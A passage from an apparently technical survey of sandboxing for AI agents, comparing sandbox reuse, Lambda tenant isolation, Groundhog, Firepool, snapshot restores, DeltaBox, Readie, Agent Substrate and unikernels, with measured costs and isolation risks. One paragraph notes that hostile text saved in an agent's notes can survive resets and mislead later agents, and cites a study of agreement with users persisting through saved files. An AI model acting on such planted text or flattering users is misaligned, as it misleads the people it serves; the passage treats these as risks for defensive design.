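But a booted machine may still have to load the customer's libraries. The two-second figure may also include steps that the 6 milliseconds leave out, so Unikraft's claim of a 300-fold improvement is unreliable. Indices says it avoids much of the remaining wait by resuming from snapshots with the libraries already loaded, which roughly halves the time of most calls. It therefore still prepares in advance, but with snapshots instead of sandboxes. Unikraft, which sells this alternative, gives no request rate, tail latency or total cost, so its account doesn't show whether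 boots stay at 6 milliseconds when hundreds of calls arrive together.

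## What isolation is lost when a warm sandbox is reused?

A platform can avoid both the wait and the rebuilding by reusing a sandbox after it finishes a job. Unlike drawing from a pool of unused sandboxes, reuse can carry leftover state from one job into the next. How much harm this does depends on whose job comes next.

### What can cross from one job to the next

An unused sandbox from a warm pool has not run any customer's code, so the accounting firm's agent finds only what the operator put into the image and what was produced while the sandbox was starting. All sandboxes from one template share its flaws, and clones of one snapshot can share secrets, but neither problem comes from another customer's work.

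When a platform reuses a sandbox for the same caller, it often does so to keep the state left by earlier work. At DeepSeek, Huang and colleagues keep file edits, installed packages and running services in place for the life of a sandbox, because later commands depend on them. This leftover state becomes a risk when the same caller starts an unrelated job, or when hostile content has already affected an earlier step.

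When a platform reuses a sandbox across callers, the leftovers belong to someone else:

| What remains | Next job is for the same caller | Next job is for another caller |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Earlier work is available, along with any mistakes in it | Private documents become readable |
| Running processes | A database is ready, or a stuck program wastes memory | A program from the first job can observe or disturb the second |
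| Memory | Libraries and cached results load faster | Cached data can turn up in the wrong customer's answer |
| Credentials | A later task may get more access than it needs | The second job can use the first customer's accounts |
| Installed packages | Nothing needs reinstalling, but an altered library stays altered | An altered library handles the second customer's data |
| Text that an agent reads | Notes help the agent continue, but hostile text can mislead it again | Hostile text that one agent saved can mislead another customer's agent |

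The table does not define "caller". If the accounting firm's software uses one account for all its clients, a platform that never reuses a sandbox across callers may still reuse one across those clients.

### What AWS Lambda keeps

Lambda, AWS's service for running short functions, freezes a function's sandbox when the function finishes and may thaw it for the next request to the same function. AWS calls this sandbox an execution environment. According to AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle*, objects that the program created outside its request-handling code stay in memory. Files also stay in the temporary folder, /tmp, which can hold between 512 MB and 10 GB. If a background process was still running when the function returned, it resumes during the next request.

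After a crash or timeout, Lambda restarts the language runtime for the next request but doesn't empty /tmp, so files from earlier requests can remain. AWS says cold starts make up under 1% of requests, so most requests probably run in an environment that has already served others.

AWS never reuses an environment for a different customer or a different version of a function, according to AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies*. This protects AWS's customers from each other, but not necessarily the people those customers serve, because data can persist for hours within one version. If a software company uses one Lambda function to check invoices for 500 accounting firms, AWS treats the company as a single customer. One firm's request can run in an environment that has just processed another firm's invoices, and a variable that the programmers forgot to clear could put one firm's data into the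 other's results.

Marin, Perino and Di Pietro (2021), in *Serverless Computing*, warn that an attacker who compromises a function can use /tmp to keep a foothold after the request ends. They suggest that providers make the folder as small as possible and inspect it after every request, though they admit that malicious code is hard to tell from an application's own data. This would be even harder with agents, because they write new programs as part of their normal work.

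The software company could deploy a separate function for each firm, or share one function and write its own clean-up code. According to a session summary from AWS's *re:Invent 2025*, separate functions can mean maintaining tens of thousands of deployments, while a shared function leaves the developers solely responsible for removing old data. Containers and rented virtual machines have the same problem when they are shared by several tenants, AWS's term for these end customers.

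In November 2025, AWS introduced a tenant isolation mode for Lambda that separates tenants using the same function (AWS, 2025). The developer sends a tenant identifier with every request. Lambda looks for an idle environment that belongs to that tenant and creates one if it finds none. Each tenant then has separate memory, cached data and /tmp, and its later requests can still reuse a warm environment.

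The mode doesn't separate permissions by tenant. According to AWS's *Tenant isolation*, all tenants' requests run with the function's single execution role, which determines what the function may do elsewhere in AWS. If that role can read a storage area with all 500 firms' invoices, code in any one firm's environment can read them too.

Tenant isolation also causes more cold starts, and AWS charges for each new environment. Developers can't combine tenant isolation with provisioned concurrency, Lambda's version of a warm pool, or with SnapStart, which starts functions from a snapshot. AWS allows at most 2,500 tenant environments, including idle ones, for every 1,000 simultaneous requests the function may handle. A service with more tenants than this limit allows can't keep an environment warm for all of them.

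AWS states in its FAQ that ordinary Lambda functions run each request in its own isolated environment. Since environments are documented to be reused, this can only mean that each one handles one request at a time. For code written by AI, AWS instead recommends Lambda MicroVMs, a separate product that gives each user or job a dedicated microVM for up to eight hours. The microVM keeps its memory and disk while suspended, so it separates users but deliberately preserves everything within one user's session.

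### Rolling back memory with Groundhog

*Groundhog* (Alzayat, Mace and colleagues, 2022) presents a system of the same name, designed to keep the speed of reuse without the leaks. It returns the function's process to a clean state after every request, so successive requests to the same function in the same container can't affect each other or see each other's data. The paper calls this property sequential request isolation.

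A manager process inside the container starts the function and sends it a dummy request with no private data. This makes the language runtime load the libraries and complete any setup it normally leaves until first use. The manager then pauses the function and takes a snapshot, copying the function's memory contents, its memory layout and each thread's processor registers into the manager's own memory.

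While the function handles a real request, Linux marks each small block of memory, called a page, that the function changes, doing so at the first write. After the function returns its result, the manager pauses it again, reverses any changes to the memory layout, copies the original contents back into the marked pages and restores the registers. It clears the marks and only then lets the next request through.

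The rollback is fast because most requests change little memory. Across 58 test functions in Python, C and JavaScript, the median request modified 3.3% of the function's memory. The rollback took a median of 3.7 milliseconds, and 16.1 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. On a server that isn't full, the caller doesn't wait for it, because the result has already been sent. Tracking the memory changes did slow requests, by a median of 1.5% and by 7% at the 95th percentile.

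On a busy server, the next request has to wait for the rollback. A function that runs for 10 milliseconds, with requests queued, would lose about a quarter of its throughput to a 3.7-millisecond rollback. In the tests, the median loss was 2.5%, but some very short functions and several JavaScript functions lost far more, and the 95th percentile was 49.6%. One JavaScript function that resizes images also took 54% longer per request, partly because JavaScript's memory clean-up can depend on how much time has passed, and each rollback disturbed its schedule. A Python function became faster because the rollback also removed memory that a bug had failed to release.

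Groundhog restores only the process. Alzayat and colleagues don't allow functions to open arbitrary files or network connections, and they rely on the platform's access controls to protect data in outside storage. If a request writes a customer's record to a shared database, the record stays there after the rollback. Any cache that should survive the rollback also has to be outside the process.

The method also depends on the kernel marking every changed page, because the manager doesn't restore unmarked pages. The team found and reported a bug that made this tracking inaccurate in Linux 5.6. Kernel developers fixed it in version 5.12.

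Groundhog (Alzayat et al.) assumes that a container handles one request at a time and that no request needs anything from the previous one. These assumptions may hold for a tool that runs the same fixed program for every caller, but they don't hold for a coding agent, which starts other programs, writes files and needs those files later. Groundhog lets its manager skip the rollback when consecutive callers trust each other, and LinkedIn's Firepool is designed around a similar distinction.

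### Firepool's rules for reuse

Firepool follows four rules that Goyal and colleagues describe.

In production, Firepool gives a used pod only to the caller that used it last. After each job, it reserves the pod for that caller for a set time so that the same agent's next step can use it. If the reservation expires, Firepool deletes the pod. A caller without a reserved pod gets one that has never run a job.

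Callers also label the jobs that belong to one session. The first job of a caller's new session may still run on the previous session's pod to avoid a wait, and Firepool then deletes that pod. Material from one session can therefore reach at most one job of the next.

Between jobs, the pod's helper program runs the reset described earlier, which clears processes, working files and shared memory in 9.3 milliseconds to 1.67 seconds. The helper also empties any storage volume marked for wiping. If it can't confirm that the reset worked, Firepool deletes the pod. In all five trials with leftovers that the helper could not remove, it reported the failure, and the next job got a new pod.

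Firepool requires callers to prove who they are with an identity token, to stop one caller from claiming another's pod by giving a false name. It also filters out user-supplied settings that could interfere with the helper program or with how the job loads its code.

### Standby pods

Deleting a pod at the end of a session is safe but slow, because the next job may have to wait 22 to 200 seconds for a new pod. To avoid this wait, Firepool keeps up to three standby pods beside each active pod on the same GPU. Each standby has already started but has run no job and uses no GPU memory. When the active job's processes have ended, Firepool gives the whole GPU to a standby and resets or deletes the old pod in the background.

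Goyal and colleagues tested this with 30 consecutive jobs, each from a new session. Jobs that found no idle pod waited a median of 0.94 seconds with standbys and 51 seconds without. The whole sequence took 337 seconds with standbys and 1,023 without. A pod that has never run anyone's code can therefore provide much of the speed usually credited to reuse, if the platform prepares it in time. A long run of such jobs can still use up the standbys, because Firepool can replace them only as fast as it can create pods.

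### How much time reuse saves

In the main test, four agents shared two H200 GPUs and made tool calls of 0.5 to 1.6 seconds, with pauses in between. The median run took 119 seconds with reuse and 1,554 seconds, or 13 times as long, with a fresh pod for every job. Loops of reinforcement-learning jobs finished 10.8 times faster with reuse.

The limit of two GPUs makes these ratios larger, because each new pod had to wait for an old one to be deleted, which also delayed the jobs behind it. The median job spent about 90 seconds in the queue, while a typical pod takes 22 seconds to start. Goyal and colleagues also ran a milder comparison with two agents, in which every job belonged to a new session but could still use a standby or run once on an old pod. Reuse made that loop 3.6 times faster but held 15% more GPU time per job, mostly because pods sat reserved between an agent's steps.

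In simulations of LinkedIn's pods without GPUs, reuse saved 10 to 35 seconds per job regardless of length, so longer jobs gained proportionally less. The speedup fell below 1.1 times for agent loops once each job lasted more than about 100 seconds, and for reinforcement-learning loops once each lasted more than about 200. It disappeared when the pauses between jobs were longer than the platform kept idle pods. At the same saving, a 20-minute session would finish only 1 to 3% sooner, so a platform that keeps one sandbox for a whole session has little reason to reuse it for another.

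During a 14-hour peak period in production, Firepool met 94.7% of 3,206 requests without creating a pod. Some of those requests got standbys or other unused pods, so the share of jobs that ran in a reused sandbox was lower. In a three-hour burst, even jobs that got a reused pod waited a median of 53 seconds, because their callers had already used up their GPU quotas.

### What Firepool's rules let through

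Firepool's reset doesn't remove the Python packages a job installs. They stay until Firepool deletes the pod, even if a later job doesn't list them, because reinstalling them each time would take too long. A caller that needs a clean environment has to request a single-use pod. Other files may also survive if a job writes them outside the places the helper program empties.

Operators can also loosen the session rule. With a strict boundary, only about half of the jobs in multi-step tasks ran in warm sandboxes. The share rose to 99% when LinkedIn treated the session label as a preference and also made the system respond to new jobs immediately. Treating the label as a preference lets leftover state pass through any number of the same caller's sessions.

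The rules protect callers from each other only if each caller is a single trusted party. LinkedIn built Firepool for its own internal work, where a caller may be one team's training program. If the caller were a service that runs agents for the accounting firm and the retailer, the two companies could share a pod unless the service identified them separately. Pods also share the server's kernel. Goyal and colleagues recommend adding microVMs where sharing a kernel isn't acceptable.

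### Is a reset sandbox as good as a new one?

A reset sandbox is equivalent to a new one only if the reset restores everything the last job changed. Coding agents often don't meet this condition. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), two well-known agent programs, SWE-agent and OpenHands, return to an earlier state by resetting the project folder with Git, a tool that tracks changes to source code. This undoes file edits but leaves running processes as they were. Rolling back only a process leaves its memory inconsistent with the files on disk.

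Amazon's grading sandboxes provide the most direct test of whether resets work. When a coding agent finishes a training task, Amazon's system applies the agent's changes in a second sandbox and runs tests there to score them. Yan and colleagues compared ways of reusing these sandboxes in 787 gradings each, using real code changes and deliberately planted leftovers. A plain reset led to 64 wrong results, including all 60 cases that followed planted leftovers.

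A more thorough method, called checked reuse, produced none. When Amazon's system creates a sandbox, it records the state of the project folder, installed packages, selected system and home files, environment settings, time zone and running processes. After each grading, it restores all of this or deletes the sandbox. The check typically takes a quarter to half a second, and the system reuses each sandbox at most eight times.

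The test found no errors in gradings that covered 86 different tasks, but it can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3.4% of all tasks. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failure in 86 tasks would still be (1 − 0.034)⁸⁶, or about 5%.

The test also provides little evidence about leftovers that nobody thought to plant. In its normal mode, the check ignores shared memory and files deep inside installed packages. It never checks folder permissions. An earlier version missed changes to files that the image's makers had modified, which the team fixed by recording the contents of those files.

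How often a sandbox passes the check depends on the work. On one set of programming tasks, only 8 of 64,199 checks led to a fresh sandbox. On another, 593 of 2,505 did, or nearly a quarter, mostly because the tests had rebuilt parts of the software or changed package records.

Restoring a sandbox to its original state doesn't help if that state was already faulty. Amazon's system reused one sandbox three times even though it had a defect before its first use, and four correct solutions received a score of zero. Yan and colleagues added a rule that retires a sandbox if it gives no result or contradicts an earlier result for the same code and tests. In a replay of 69,812 gradings, the rule caught two of three faulty sandboxes but also discarded three healthy ones.

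Checked reuse created 29% fewer sandboxes per grading than a pool of single-use sandboxes, a modest saving for this much checking. But reused sandboxes also sat idle between jobs, and in replays of eight recorded workloads, creating each sandbox on demand used the least total sandbox time. Amazon leaves reuse off by default.

Agents that operate desktop programs leave behind more state. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), which trains such agents, requires that no open document or file handle from one session survive into the next with old contents. Before reusing a slot, the system stops new input, waits for pending saves and background work to finish, and gives the next session new connections, so that a delayed click can't land in the wrong document. It gives a private environment to any program it can't safely separate this way.

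### Carrying over only what the next job needs

A platform can destroy the sandbox and copy only chosen files into a new one, so it doesn't have to find everything a job has changed. Any forgotten process or altered system file disappears with the old sandbox. *TenonAgent* (2026) sets conditions for doing this safely between an agent's actions. The conversation and the record of progress must be stored outside the sandbox. Each action must run as a new process, which must have fully ended and had its result recorded. Anything later actions need must be in designated folders. If the agent depends on a running server or an open Python session, TenonAgent keeps the old sandbox.

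The accounting firm's agent could work this way if it saved its extracted figures to a file after each step. But it would lose the libraries loaded in memory and need a new sandbox each time, which would bring back the overhead of creating one.

Text is harder to screen than processes or packages. The same file can hold a note about which invoices the agent has checked and a sentence planted to mislead it, and both survive a reset that keeps the agent's notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) deliberately keeps an agent's files from one conversation to the next to study whether a tendency to agree with users carries over with them. In each run, the agent has a five-turn chat during which it may save files. The benchmark then clears the agent's running state and asks three follow-up questions, with only the saved files available. Before the next run, it discards or restores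 the entire sandbox, including those files. A hosted service can't discard the notes of an agent that is supposed to remember its user, so anything hostile in them can follow the agent into a brand-new sandbox.

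## Can restoring a snapshot replace the warm pool?

A warm pool keeps sandboxes running in case someone needs them, while a snapshot stores the same prepared state in a file. The platform starts a sandbox once, loads the language runtime and libraries, saves the memory and disk, and later restores as many copies as it needs. A stored snapshot uses no processor time, so a platform can keep snapshots of far more images than it could keep pools for.

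However, a restored sandbox is not always ready for work immediately, and restoring one still needs some resources prepared on the host. Copies of one snapshot also start out identical, which creates a security problem that separately started sandboxes don't have.

### How a restore works

To take a snapshot of a microVM, the host pauses it once the libraries have loaded. It then saves the guest's memory, the registers of its virtual processors and the state of its devices. It must save the disk at the same moment, because the files on it must match the state of the programs in memory.

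To restore the snapshot, the host starts a new virtual machine monitor and maps the file of saved memory into it. Mapping only records which part of the file belongs to which part of the guest's memory, so it is fast even for a large file. The host then loads the registers and device state, and the guest continues from the instruction where it stopped. When the guest touches a page that isn't in memory yet, the processor interrupts it while the host fetches the page. Before the guest writes to a page, the kernel gives it a private copy. This technique, called copy-on-write, leaves the file unchanged for other restores.

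Every copy restored from a snapshot starts with the original's network address, so the host has to keep the copies apart, for example by giving each its own network namespace and translating its address. Programs usually have to reopen any connections that were open when the host took the snapshot, because the servers at the other end have no record of the copies.

A snapshot doesn't contain the resources a microVM needs on the host. Hu, Li and Yang (2026) point out in *Aquifer* that each microVM still needs its own monitor process, cgroup, namespaces and virtual network devices. Their system therefore keeps a pool of empty microVMs with these already in place and loads a snapshot into one when a request arrives.

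A pool of empty microVMs is still a warm pool, but any snapshot can be loaded into any of them. In the earlier calculation, separate pools needed 500 places to handle 20 requests per second spread over 100 images with a 5-second refill. One shared pool of empty microVMs with the same refill time would need 117, and none of them would hold a customer's libraries in memory.

### Waiting for the guest

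A virtual machine may not answer requests for some time after it resumes. *DeltaBox* reports restore times for two microVM systems, E2B and CubeSandbox, which the team ran on its own server. The test replayed a coding agent's search for a software fix, with the agent repeatedly returning to an earlier state to try something else.

An E2B restore took 424.7 milliseconds on average. About 61% of that, or 259 milliseconds, passed between the virtual machine resuming and the agent's first response. Restarting E2B's helper program inside the guest brought the share to 85%. CubeSandbox took 643.9 milliseconds, of which about 348 milliseconds, or 54%, was spent waiting for the first response. Restoring files took little time on either system.

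Some of the wait probably comes from loading memory on demand, since almost none of a guest's pages are in memory when it has just resumed. Measuring start time only until the virtual machine resumes would leave out more than half of the delay on both systems.

For comparison, claiming a ready sandbox from a Kubernetes warm pool takes 100 to 200 milliseconds, not counting the time a program inside takes to respond. A restore is therefore likely to be somewhat slower than a stocked pool but much faster than a cold start of several seconds. The difference between a restore and a stocked pool hardly matters for an agent whose model takes seconds to reply.

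Saving a snapshot can take longer than restoring one. In the same test, saving took 1,072 milliseconds on E2B and 840 on CubeSandbox. A platform that prepares one snapshot per image has this delay only once, in advance, but an agent that saves its state after every action has it each time.

### Going back without restarting the machine

DeltaBox avoids most of this delay by leaving the virtual machine running and restoring only the agent's process and files. It relies on little changing between steps. In the recorded searches, a step changed on average 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of its files.

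To save the files, DeltaBox makes the current writable layer read-only and puts an empty one on top. To restore them, it switches back to the list of layers that was in use at the chosen point. Linux normally doesn't let this list change after the file system is mounted, so DeltaBox uses a modified file system that can switch lists while programs have files open. The switch takes 0.19 milliseconds.

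DeltaBox saves the agent's memory by having the agent's process copy itself with *fork*, a standard Linux operation, and freezing the copy as a template. Forking is fast because the two processes share each memory page until one of them writes to it. To restore the saved state, DeltaBox kills the current process and forks the template. It also writes the process's state to disk in the background, in case it has to discard the template to free memory.

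A restore took 1.86 milliseconds on average from a template and 9.29 milliseconds from the disk. Saving took 10.83 milliseconds but didn't delay the agent, which was waiting for the model at the time. Across 12 recorded searches, saving and restoring took 1 to 2% of the total time with DeltaBox, 41.5% with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox.

The same method can start many copies for training, where several attempts at a task begin from one prepared state. DeltaBox created up to 64 copies in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. In a test that ran until every copy had checked its inherited memory, it was 10.4 to 24.7 times faster than E2B and CubeSandbox. The team calculated that if training had to wait for the sandboxes, the GPUs would be busy 95 to 97% of the time with DeltaBox, 66 to 67% with E2B and 47 to 57% with CubeSandbox.

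These speeds come with weaker separation. All of DeltaBox's copies run in one virtual machine and share its guest kernel, whereas E2B and CubeSandbox usually give each copy its own virtual machine. The accounting firm could use DeltaBox to let its agent try five ways of reconciling a ledger. But if a platform used DeltaBox to separate the firm from the retailer, the two customers would share a kernel. To avoid that, the platform would need to run DeltaBox inside a separate microVM for each customer, and those microVMs would still have to come from a pool, a snapshot or a cold start.

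Forking is safe only when the process has a single thread, so DeltaBox moves the agent's network connections to a separate program and falls back on the disk copy if other threads or child processes are running. Templates also accumulate, and without a limit, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 saved states. Restoring a saved state doesn't undo changes outside the sandbox, such as a record the agent has written to a remote database.

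### Where to keep the snapshots

A platform with thousands of images can't keep all its snapshots on every server. Sivaraman and colleagues tested a store that delivered 100 MB per second after a 20-millisecond delay. At that speed, a full 1.5 GiB memory image would take 16 seconds to arrive, longer than many cold starts.

Most of that image is empty. Hu and colleagues examined snapshots of nine short functions with 1.5 GiB of memory each and found that 82.8% of pages contained only zeros. When they ran each function 16 times with different inputs, it touched only about 5.5% of all pages. The remaining pages held data that the function never used. Leaving out the zeros would cut the transfer to just under 3 seconds, and sending only the pages the function touches would cut it to about 0.9 seconds.

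Their system, Aquifer, stores frequently used pages in a memory device that a small group of servers shares over CXL, a standard that lets a processor read the device almost as if it were the processor's own memory. It stores rarely used pages in spare memory elsewhere in the data centre, which servers read over the network. Before resuming a microVM, Aquifer copies in all the frequently used pages. It fetches the rarely used pages only if the guest accesses them, and supplies new blank pages for those that contain only zeros.

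Mapping the shared pages copy-on-write instead of copying them would have avoided few copies, because the functions wrote to about 99% of the pages they used. The pages were also scattered over more than 4,000 separate stretches of memory per snapshot, and mapping took 2.6 times as long per page as copying. Copy-on-write may therefore save less memory than one would expect, because copies of a snapshot mainly share pages that they don't use.

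Across the nine functions, Aquifer finished requests 2.2 times faster than Firecracker when Firecracker fetched every page over the network on demand. It was only 1.1 times faster than REAP, an earlier method that also loads recorded pages in advance, and REAP was faster on a video function. Most of the gain thus seems to come from loading the right pages early rather than from the new hardware. The tests also emulated the CXL device, using memory attached to a second processor in the same machine.

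Aquifer identifies which pages to load by replaying earlier requests to the same function. An agent's sandbox is less predictable because the model writes a different program each time. The pages holding the kernel, the Python interpreter and common libraries should still recur, but Hu and colleagues didn't test agents.

### Choosing what a snapshot contains

A platform that runs known functions can make one snapshot for each. A platform that runs agents' code has to choose which libraries to include in a snapshot before it has seen the code. If it includes too few, the script has to import the rest, and if it includes too many, the snapshot takes longer to restore.

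Readie, the system by Sivaraman and colleagues whose image timings appeared earlier, keeps a small set of snapshots and picks one for each script. Each snapshot holds a Python process that has already imported certain packages. The team restored 50 snapshots of different sizes and fitted a line to the results. For a snapshot of *S* megabytes, the predicted start time in seconds is

T = 0.32 + 0.0031 × S + import time of the missing packages.

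Creating a sandbox takes a fixed 0.32 seconds. Each additional 100 MB adds 0.31 seconds, whether or not the script uses it.

Suppose the accounting firm's agent writes a script that needs NumPy, pandas, scikit-learn, Matplotlib and PyTorch. Readie's planning data contains a small snapshot with the first four and a larger one with PyTorch and some language-processing packages:

| Snapshot | Restore | Missing imports | Total |
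|---|---|---|---|
| Small, without PyTorch | 0.44 s | 14.8 s | 15.2 s |
| Large, with PyTorch | 0.86 s | 13.6 s | 14.5 s |

Readie would choose the large snapshot, although it takes twice as long to restore as the small one. By the formula, the small snapshot holds about 39 MB and the large one about 174 MB. A third snapshot containing everything in both would be at most 213 MB, so it would restore in under a second with nothing left to import.

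The combined snapshot would slow down every script that needs only the small one by up to 0.54 seconds. For a platform that could keep only one snapshot, the combined one would be better if more than about 4% of scripts needed PyTorch. That threshold assumes PyTorch takes 14.8 seconds to import, a time that is probably so long because the team emptied the server's file cache before measuring each package. If the import took 2.8 seconds, the longest time measured with compiled bytecode in the earlier test, the threshold would be about 19%.

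Readie can keep more than one snapshot. It takes a collection of past scripts and a storage limit, then repeatedly adds the snapshot that most reduces the total predicted start time, until no more fit or none would help. From 15,299 scripts and a 10 GB limit, it chose 33 snapshots.

On 1,535 other scripts from the same sources, the average start took 0.77 seconds. The published range of 3 to 22 times faster depends on the alternative:

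| Method | Total start time | Compared with Readie |
|---|---|---|
| Install packages for each script | 7.31 h | 22 times as long |
| One large shared image | 2.07 h | 6.3 times as long |
| One snapshot per set of packages | 0.98 h | 3 times as long |
| Readie | 0.33 h | |

Every method in the comparison had 15 GB of storage. Keeping one snapshot per set of packages was slow under that limit because most of the snapshots had to come from remote storage. That method took 0.23 hours when the server had room for all 279 GB of snapshots, and Readie took 0.22 hours with 20 GB. Sharing therefore saves storage without slowing the start, as long as new scripts resemble the old ones.

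Readie was slower on 832 scripts that another agent wrote without knowledge of the planning data. Its average start time rose to 1.86 seconds, and the 95th percentile rose from 1.57 to 7.07 seconds. Readie was still more than three times as fast as the shared image.

The choice of snapshot also helps only at the start of a session. In recorded agent sessions, 30.8% needed new packages after the first turn, and those sessions kept needing new ones until turn 3.7 on average. Readie keeps the sandbox for the rest of the session, so these later packages load normally.

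Users notice a faster start less when the task is long. On three sets of data-analysis tasks for agents, Readie cut the start time by a factor of about nine but the total time only from 4.40 to 3.35 hours. On the set with the shortest tasks, the total time fell by a factor of 13.

Some preloaded packages modify other packages when Python imports them, so a script could also behave differently because of a library it never imported. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest keeping such packages out of the snapshots and importing them after the restore.

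### Suspending idle agents

The snapshots above let a new sandbox skip its preparation. Because a session is idle most of the time, a platform can also take a snapshot of a session in progress, free the server while the user is away, and restore the session when the next message arrives.

Williams and Nardini estimate how much of a day a coding agent needs a machine. They assume two prompts an hour and take the average work per prompt, 396.3 seconds, from a study of GitHub Copilot sessions. If the platform suspends the agent after *τ* seconds without activity, and the pauses are longer than that, the agent occupies a machine for

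2 × (396.3 + τ) / 3,600

of each hour. With a two-minute limit, this is 29%. With the 15-minute idle limit that AgentCore uses by default, it would be 72%. A short limit saves the most but makes users wait for a restore more often.

Google created Agent Substrate, an open-source system for suspending agents on Kubernetes, and gave it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in November 2026. It keeps a warm pool of running pods, called workers. When an agent is idle, the system saves its memory and files to object storage and frees the worker. When the next request arrives, the system restores the agent on any available worker. Royal and Hockin explain that the project bypasses part of Kubernetes's control plane, which was not designed for millions of short tool calls.

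Agent Substrate's developers say it resumes an agent in under 500 milliseconds and can handle more than 500 suspensions and resumptions per second. That rate is far above the 32 sandboxes per second that Amazon's Sandman created in one test, but Agent Substrate moves agents onto existing pods. The developers don't give the snapshot size or the number of servers, which both affect these results. At 100 MB per second, for example, half a second is enough to fetch only 50 MB. An agent with a larger working memory would need faster storage, a copy near the worker, or pages loaded on demand after it resumes.

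The project's demonstration runs about 250 agents on eight workers, each of which runs one active agent at a time. This works only if the average agent occupies a worker no more than 3.2% of the time. If agents occupied workers 29% of the time, as in the coding example, 250 agents would occupy 72 workers on average and more at busy times.

When idle agents hold every worker, a new request waits up to five seconds by default and then fails. Agent Substrate doesn't suspend idle agents by itself, so the developer's software has to determine when to suspend them. AX, a Google program that manages agents on top of Agent Substrate, currently restores only the files and restarts the agent's processes from scratch. An agent that was holding the accounting firm's figures in an open Python session would lose them.

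Suspending agents also brings back the problem of reuse, because each worker serves one agent after another. Agent Substrate gives each agent its own microVM or gVisor sandbox and clears the worker's local state between runs. The separation between customers therefore depends partly on how completely it clears that state.

### How many agents fit on one server

Google also measured how many agents one server could hold before health checks began to fail regularly. Williams and Linde (2026), in *Do more with less*, used a virtual machine with 48 virtual processors as the server and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as the agent:

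| Arrangement | Agents on the server |
|---|---|
| MicroVMs, always running | 61 |
| gVisor, always running | 88 |
| Suspension, with warm pools for sudden demand | 133 |
| Suspension, with the server heavily overbooked | 274 |

Changing from microVMs to gVisor raised the number by 44%, because gVisor needs no guest kernel for each agent. Suspension made a larger difference, but the last two rows include agents that were not running, so the test doesn't show that the server could run 274 agents at once. Google didn't publish a result for suspended microVMs, so it is unclear how much of the final figure depends on gVisor.

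The densest arrangement kept start-up under five seconds, although Williams and Linde say elsewhere that resuming takes milliseconds. Both figures can be right if a single resumption takes milliseconds and the five seconds include waiting for space on a full server. The 133-agent arrangement is meant for customers who can't accept that wait. It holds half as many agents as the densest one because part of the server stays free for sudden demand, as it would with any warm pool.

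Google is preparing a hosted service of this kind. *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* (Venkatapathy and Jnagal, 2026) presents it as a response to the prospect of running hundreds of millions of agents. *Google Cloud Plans Preview of Isolated Agent Compute Engine* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that each agent gets a microVM with its own guest kernel, and that credentials stay outside the microVM. The service can suspend an idle microVM, restore it from a saved state, and share memory between microVMs by copy-on-write. Google's Gemini work agent already runs on it. In October 2026, Google planned a customer preview in the following months but gave no firm date or price.

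### When copies are too alike

A computer generates secret keys from the internal state of a random-number generator. Two sandboxes restored from one snapshot start with the same state and may produce the same random numbers. Suppose the accounting firm's agent and the retailer's agent start from the same snapshot, and each creates a key to encrypt its files. Hostile code in the retailer's sandbox could work out the firm's key by running its own generator, without breaking out of the sandbox.

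This problem also affects identifiers that are supposed to be unique and the one-time numbers that many encryption methods rely on. If a program uses the same one-time number twice with the same key, an attacker may be able to read the messages. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), by Brooker, Catangiu and colleagues at AWS, proposed two additions to Linux. One would let a program mark memory for the system to erase when it suspends the machine, so that secrets never enter the snapshot. The other would give programs a counter that changes after every restore, so that they can detect this and replace their random state.

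Linux 5.18 later adopted a related mechanism for its own random number generator. A hypervisor such as Firecracker gives each virtual machine an identifier and changes it on every restore. When the guest kernel detects the change, it mixes new randomness into the generator. The guest resumes slightly before this happens, so a program could still draw a repeated number in that interval.

Programs that keep their own random state need a separate remedy. Python's *random* module, for example, seeds itself when a program first imports it. If that happens before the snapshot, every restored copy produces the same sequence until something reseeds it. Python reseeds the module after a fork, but restoring a snapshot doesn't trigger this. The module isn't meant for generating secrets, and Python's *secrets* module gets fresh randomness from the operating system each time. But ten agents that each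 use *random* to sample invoices for an audit could all pick the same ones.

Every restored copy has the keys that existed when the platform took the snapshot, and new randomness doesn't change them. The platform therefore has to take the snapshot before any key or access token exists and add them after the restore, as with the late binding of sandboxes from a warm pool. AWS likewise tells developers who use SnapStart to create unique values after the restore. Deleted secrets can also remain in memory that a program has released. Hu and colleagues set the guest kernel to overwrite released memory with zeros, which keeps those secrets out of the snapshot and makes it smaller.

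The layout of memory is harder to change after a restore, because a program's memory is full of references to the existing addresses. Operating systems place programs at random addresses because many attacks need to know where a particular piece of code is. All copies of a snapshot have the same layout, so an attacker who rents one sandbox can learn the addresses and use them to attack the others. A platform can limit how many sandboxes share a layout, and for how long, by making several snapshots of each image from separate starts and replacing them often.

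Sharing pages between copies also leaks information. A program can sometimes tell from how long a read takes whether another sandbox has recently used the same physical page. Aquifer avoids this for the pages it loads by making private copies, which use more memory.

An agent that resumes from its own snapshot has fewer of these problems, because only one copy runs at a time. But its snapshot holds everything the agent had in memory, including the client's ledger and any passwords it was using. The platform has to encrypt that file, restrict who can read it and delete it when the session ends. It also has to make sure a retry after a failed restore doesn't start the same session twice.

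## How do unikernels compare with containers and microVMs?

Snapshots let a platform avoid repeating a slow boot, while unikernels shorten the boot itself because the virtual machine holds little besides one application. The smallest unikernels boot in under 10 milliseconds. But a unikernel is built around one application, so it is poorly suited to an agent, which runs whatever program the model writes next.

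### Building and booting a unikernel

In an ordinary virtual machine, the guest kernel and the application have separate areas of memory. To read a file, the application makes a system call. The processor switches into a privileged mode, the kernel checks the request and carries it out, and the processor switches back. This protects the kernel from faulty or hostile programs, but it takes time, and a machine that runs only one trusted program gains little from it.

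To build a unikernel for a web server, a developer picks libraries for the operating system functions the server uses, such as memory management, a scheduler, a network stack and drivers for the hypervisor's virtual devices. A linker then combines the compiled libraries and server into one image. In most designs, the application and kernel share a single address space with no isolation between them, so a system call becomes an ordinary function call. The image has no shell, user accounts or other programs.

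To boot a unikernel, a monitor such as Firecracker loads the image into the virtual machine's memory and starts the virtual processor. The unikernel sets up its memory and its few devices, then calls the application. A Linux guest also initializes many subsystems that the application may never use, mounts a file system and starts a first process, which then starts the application.

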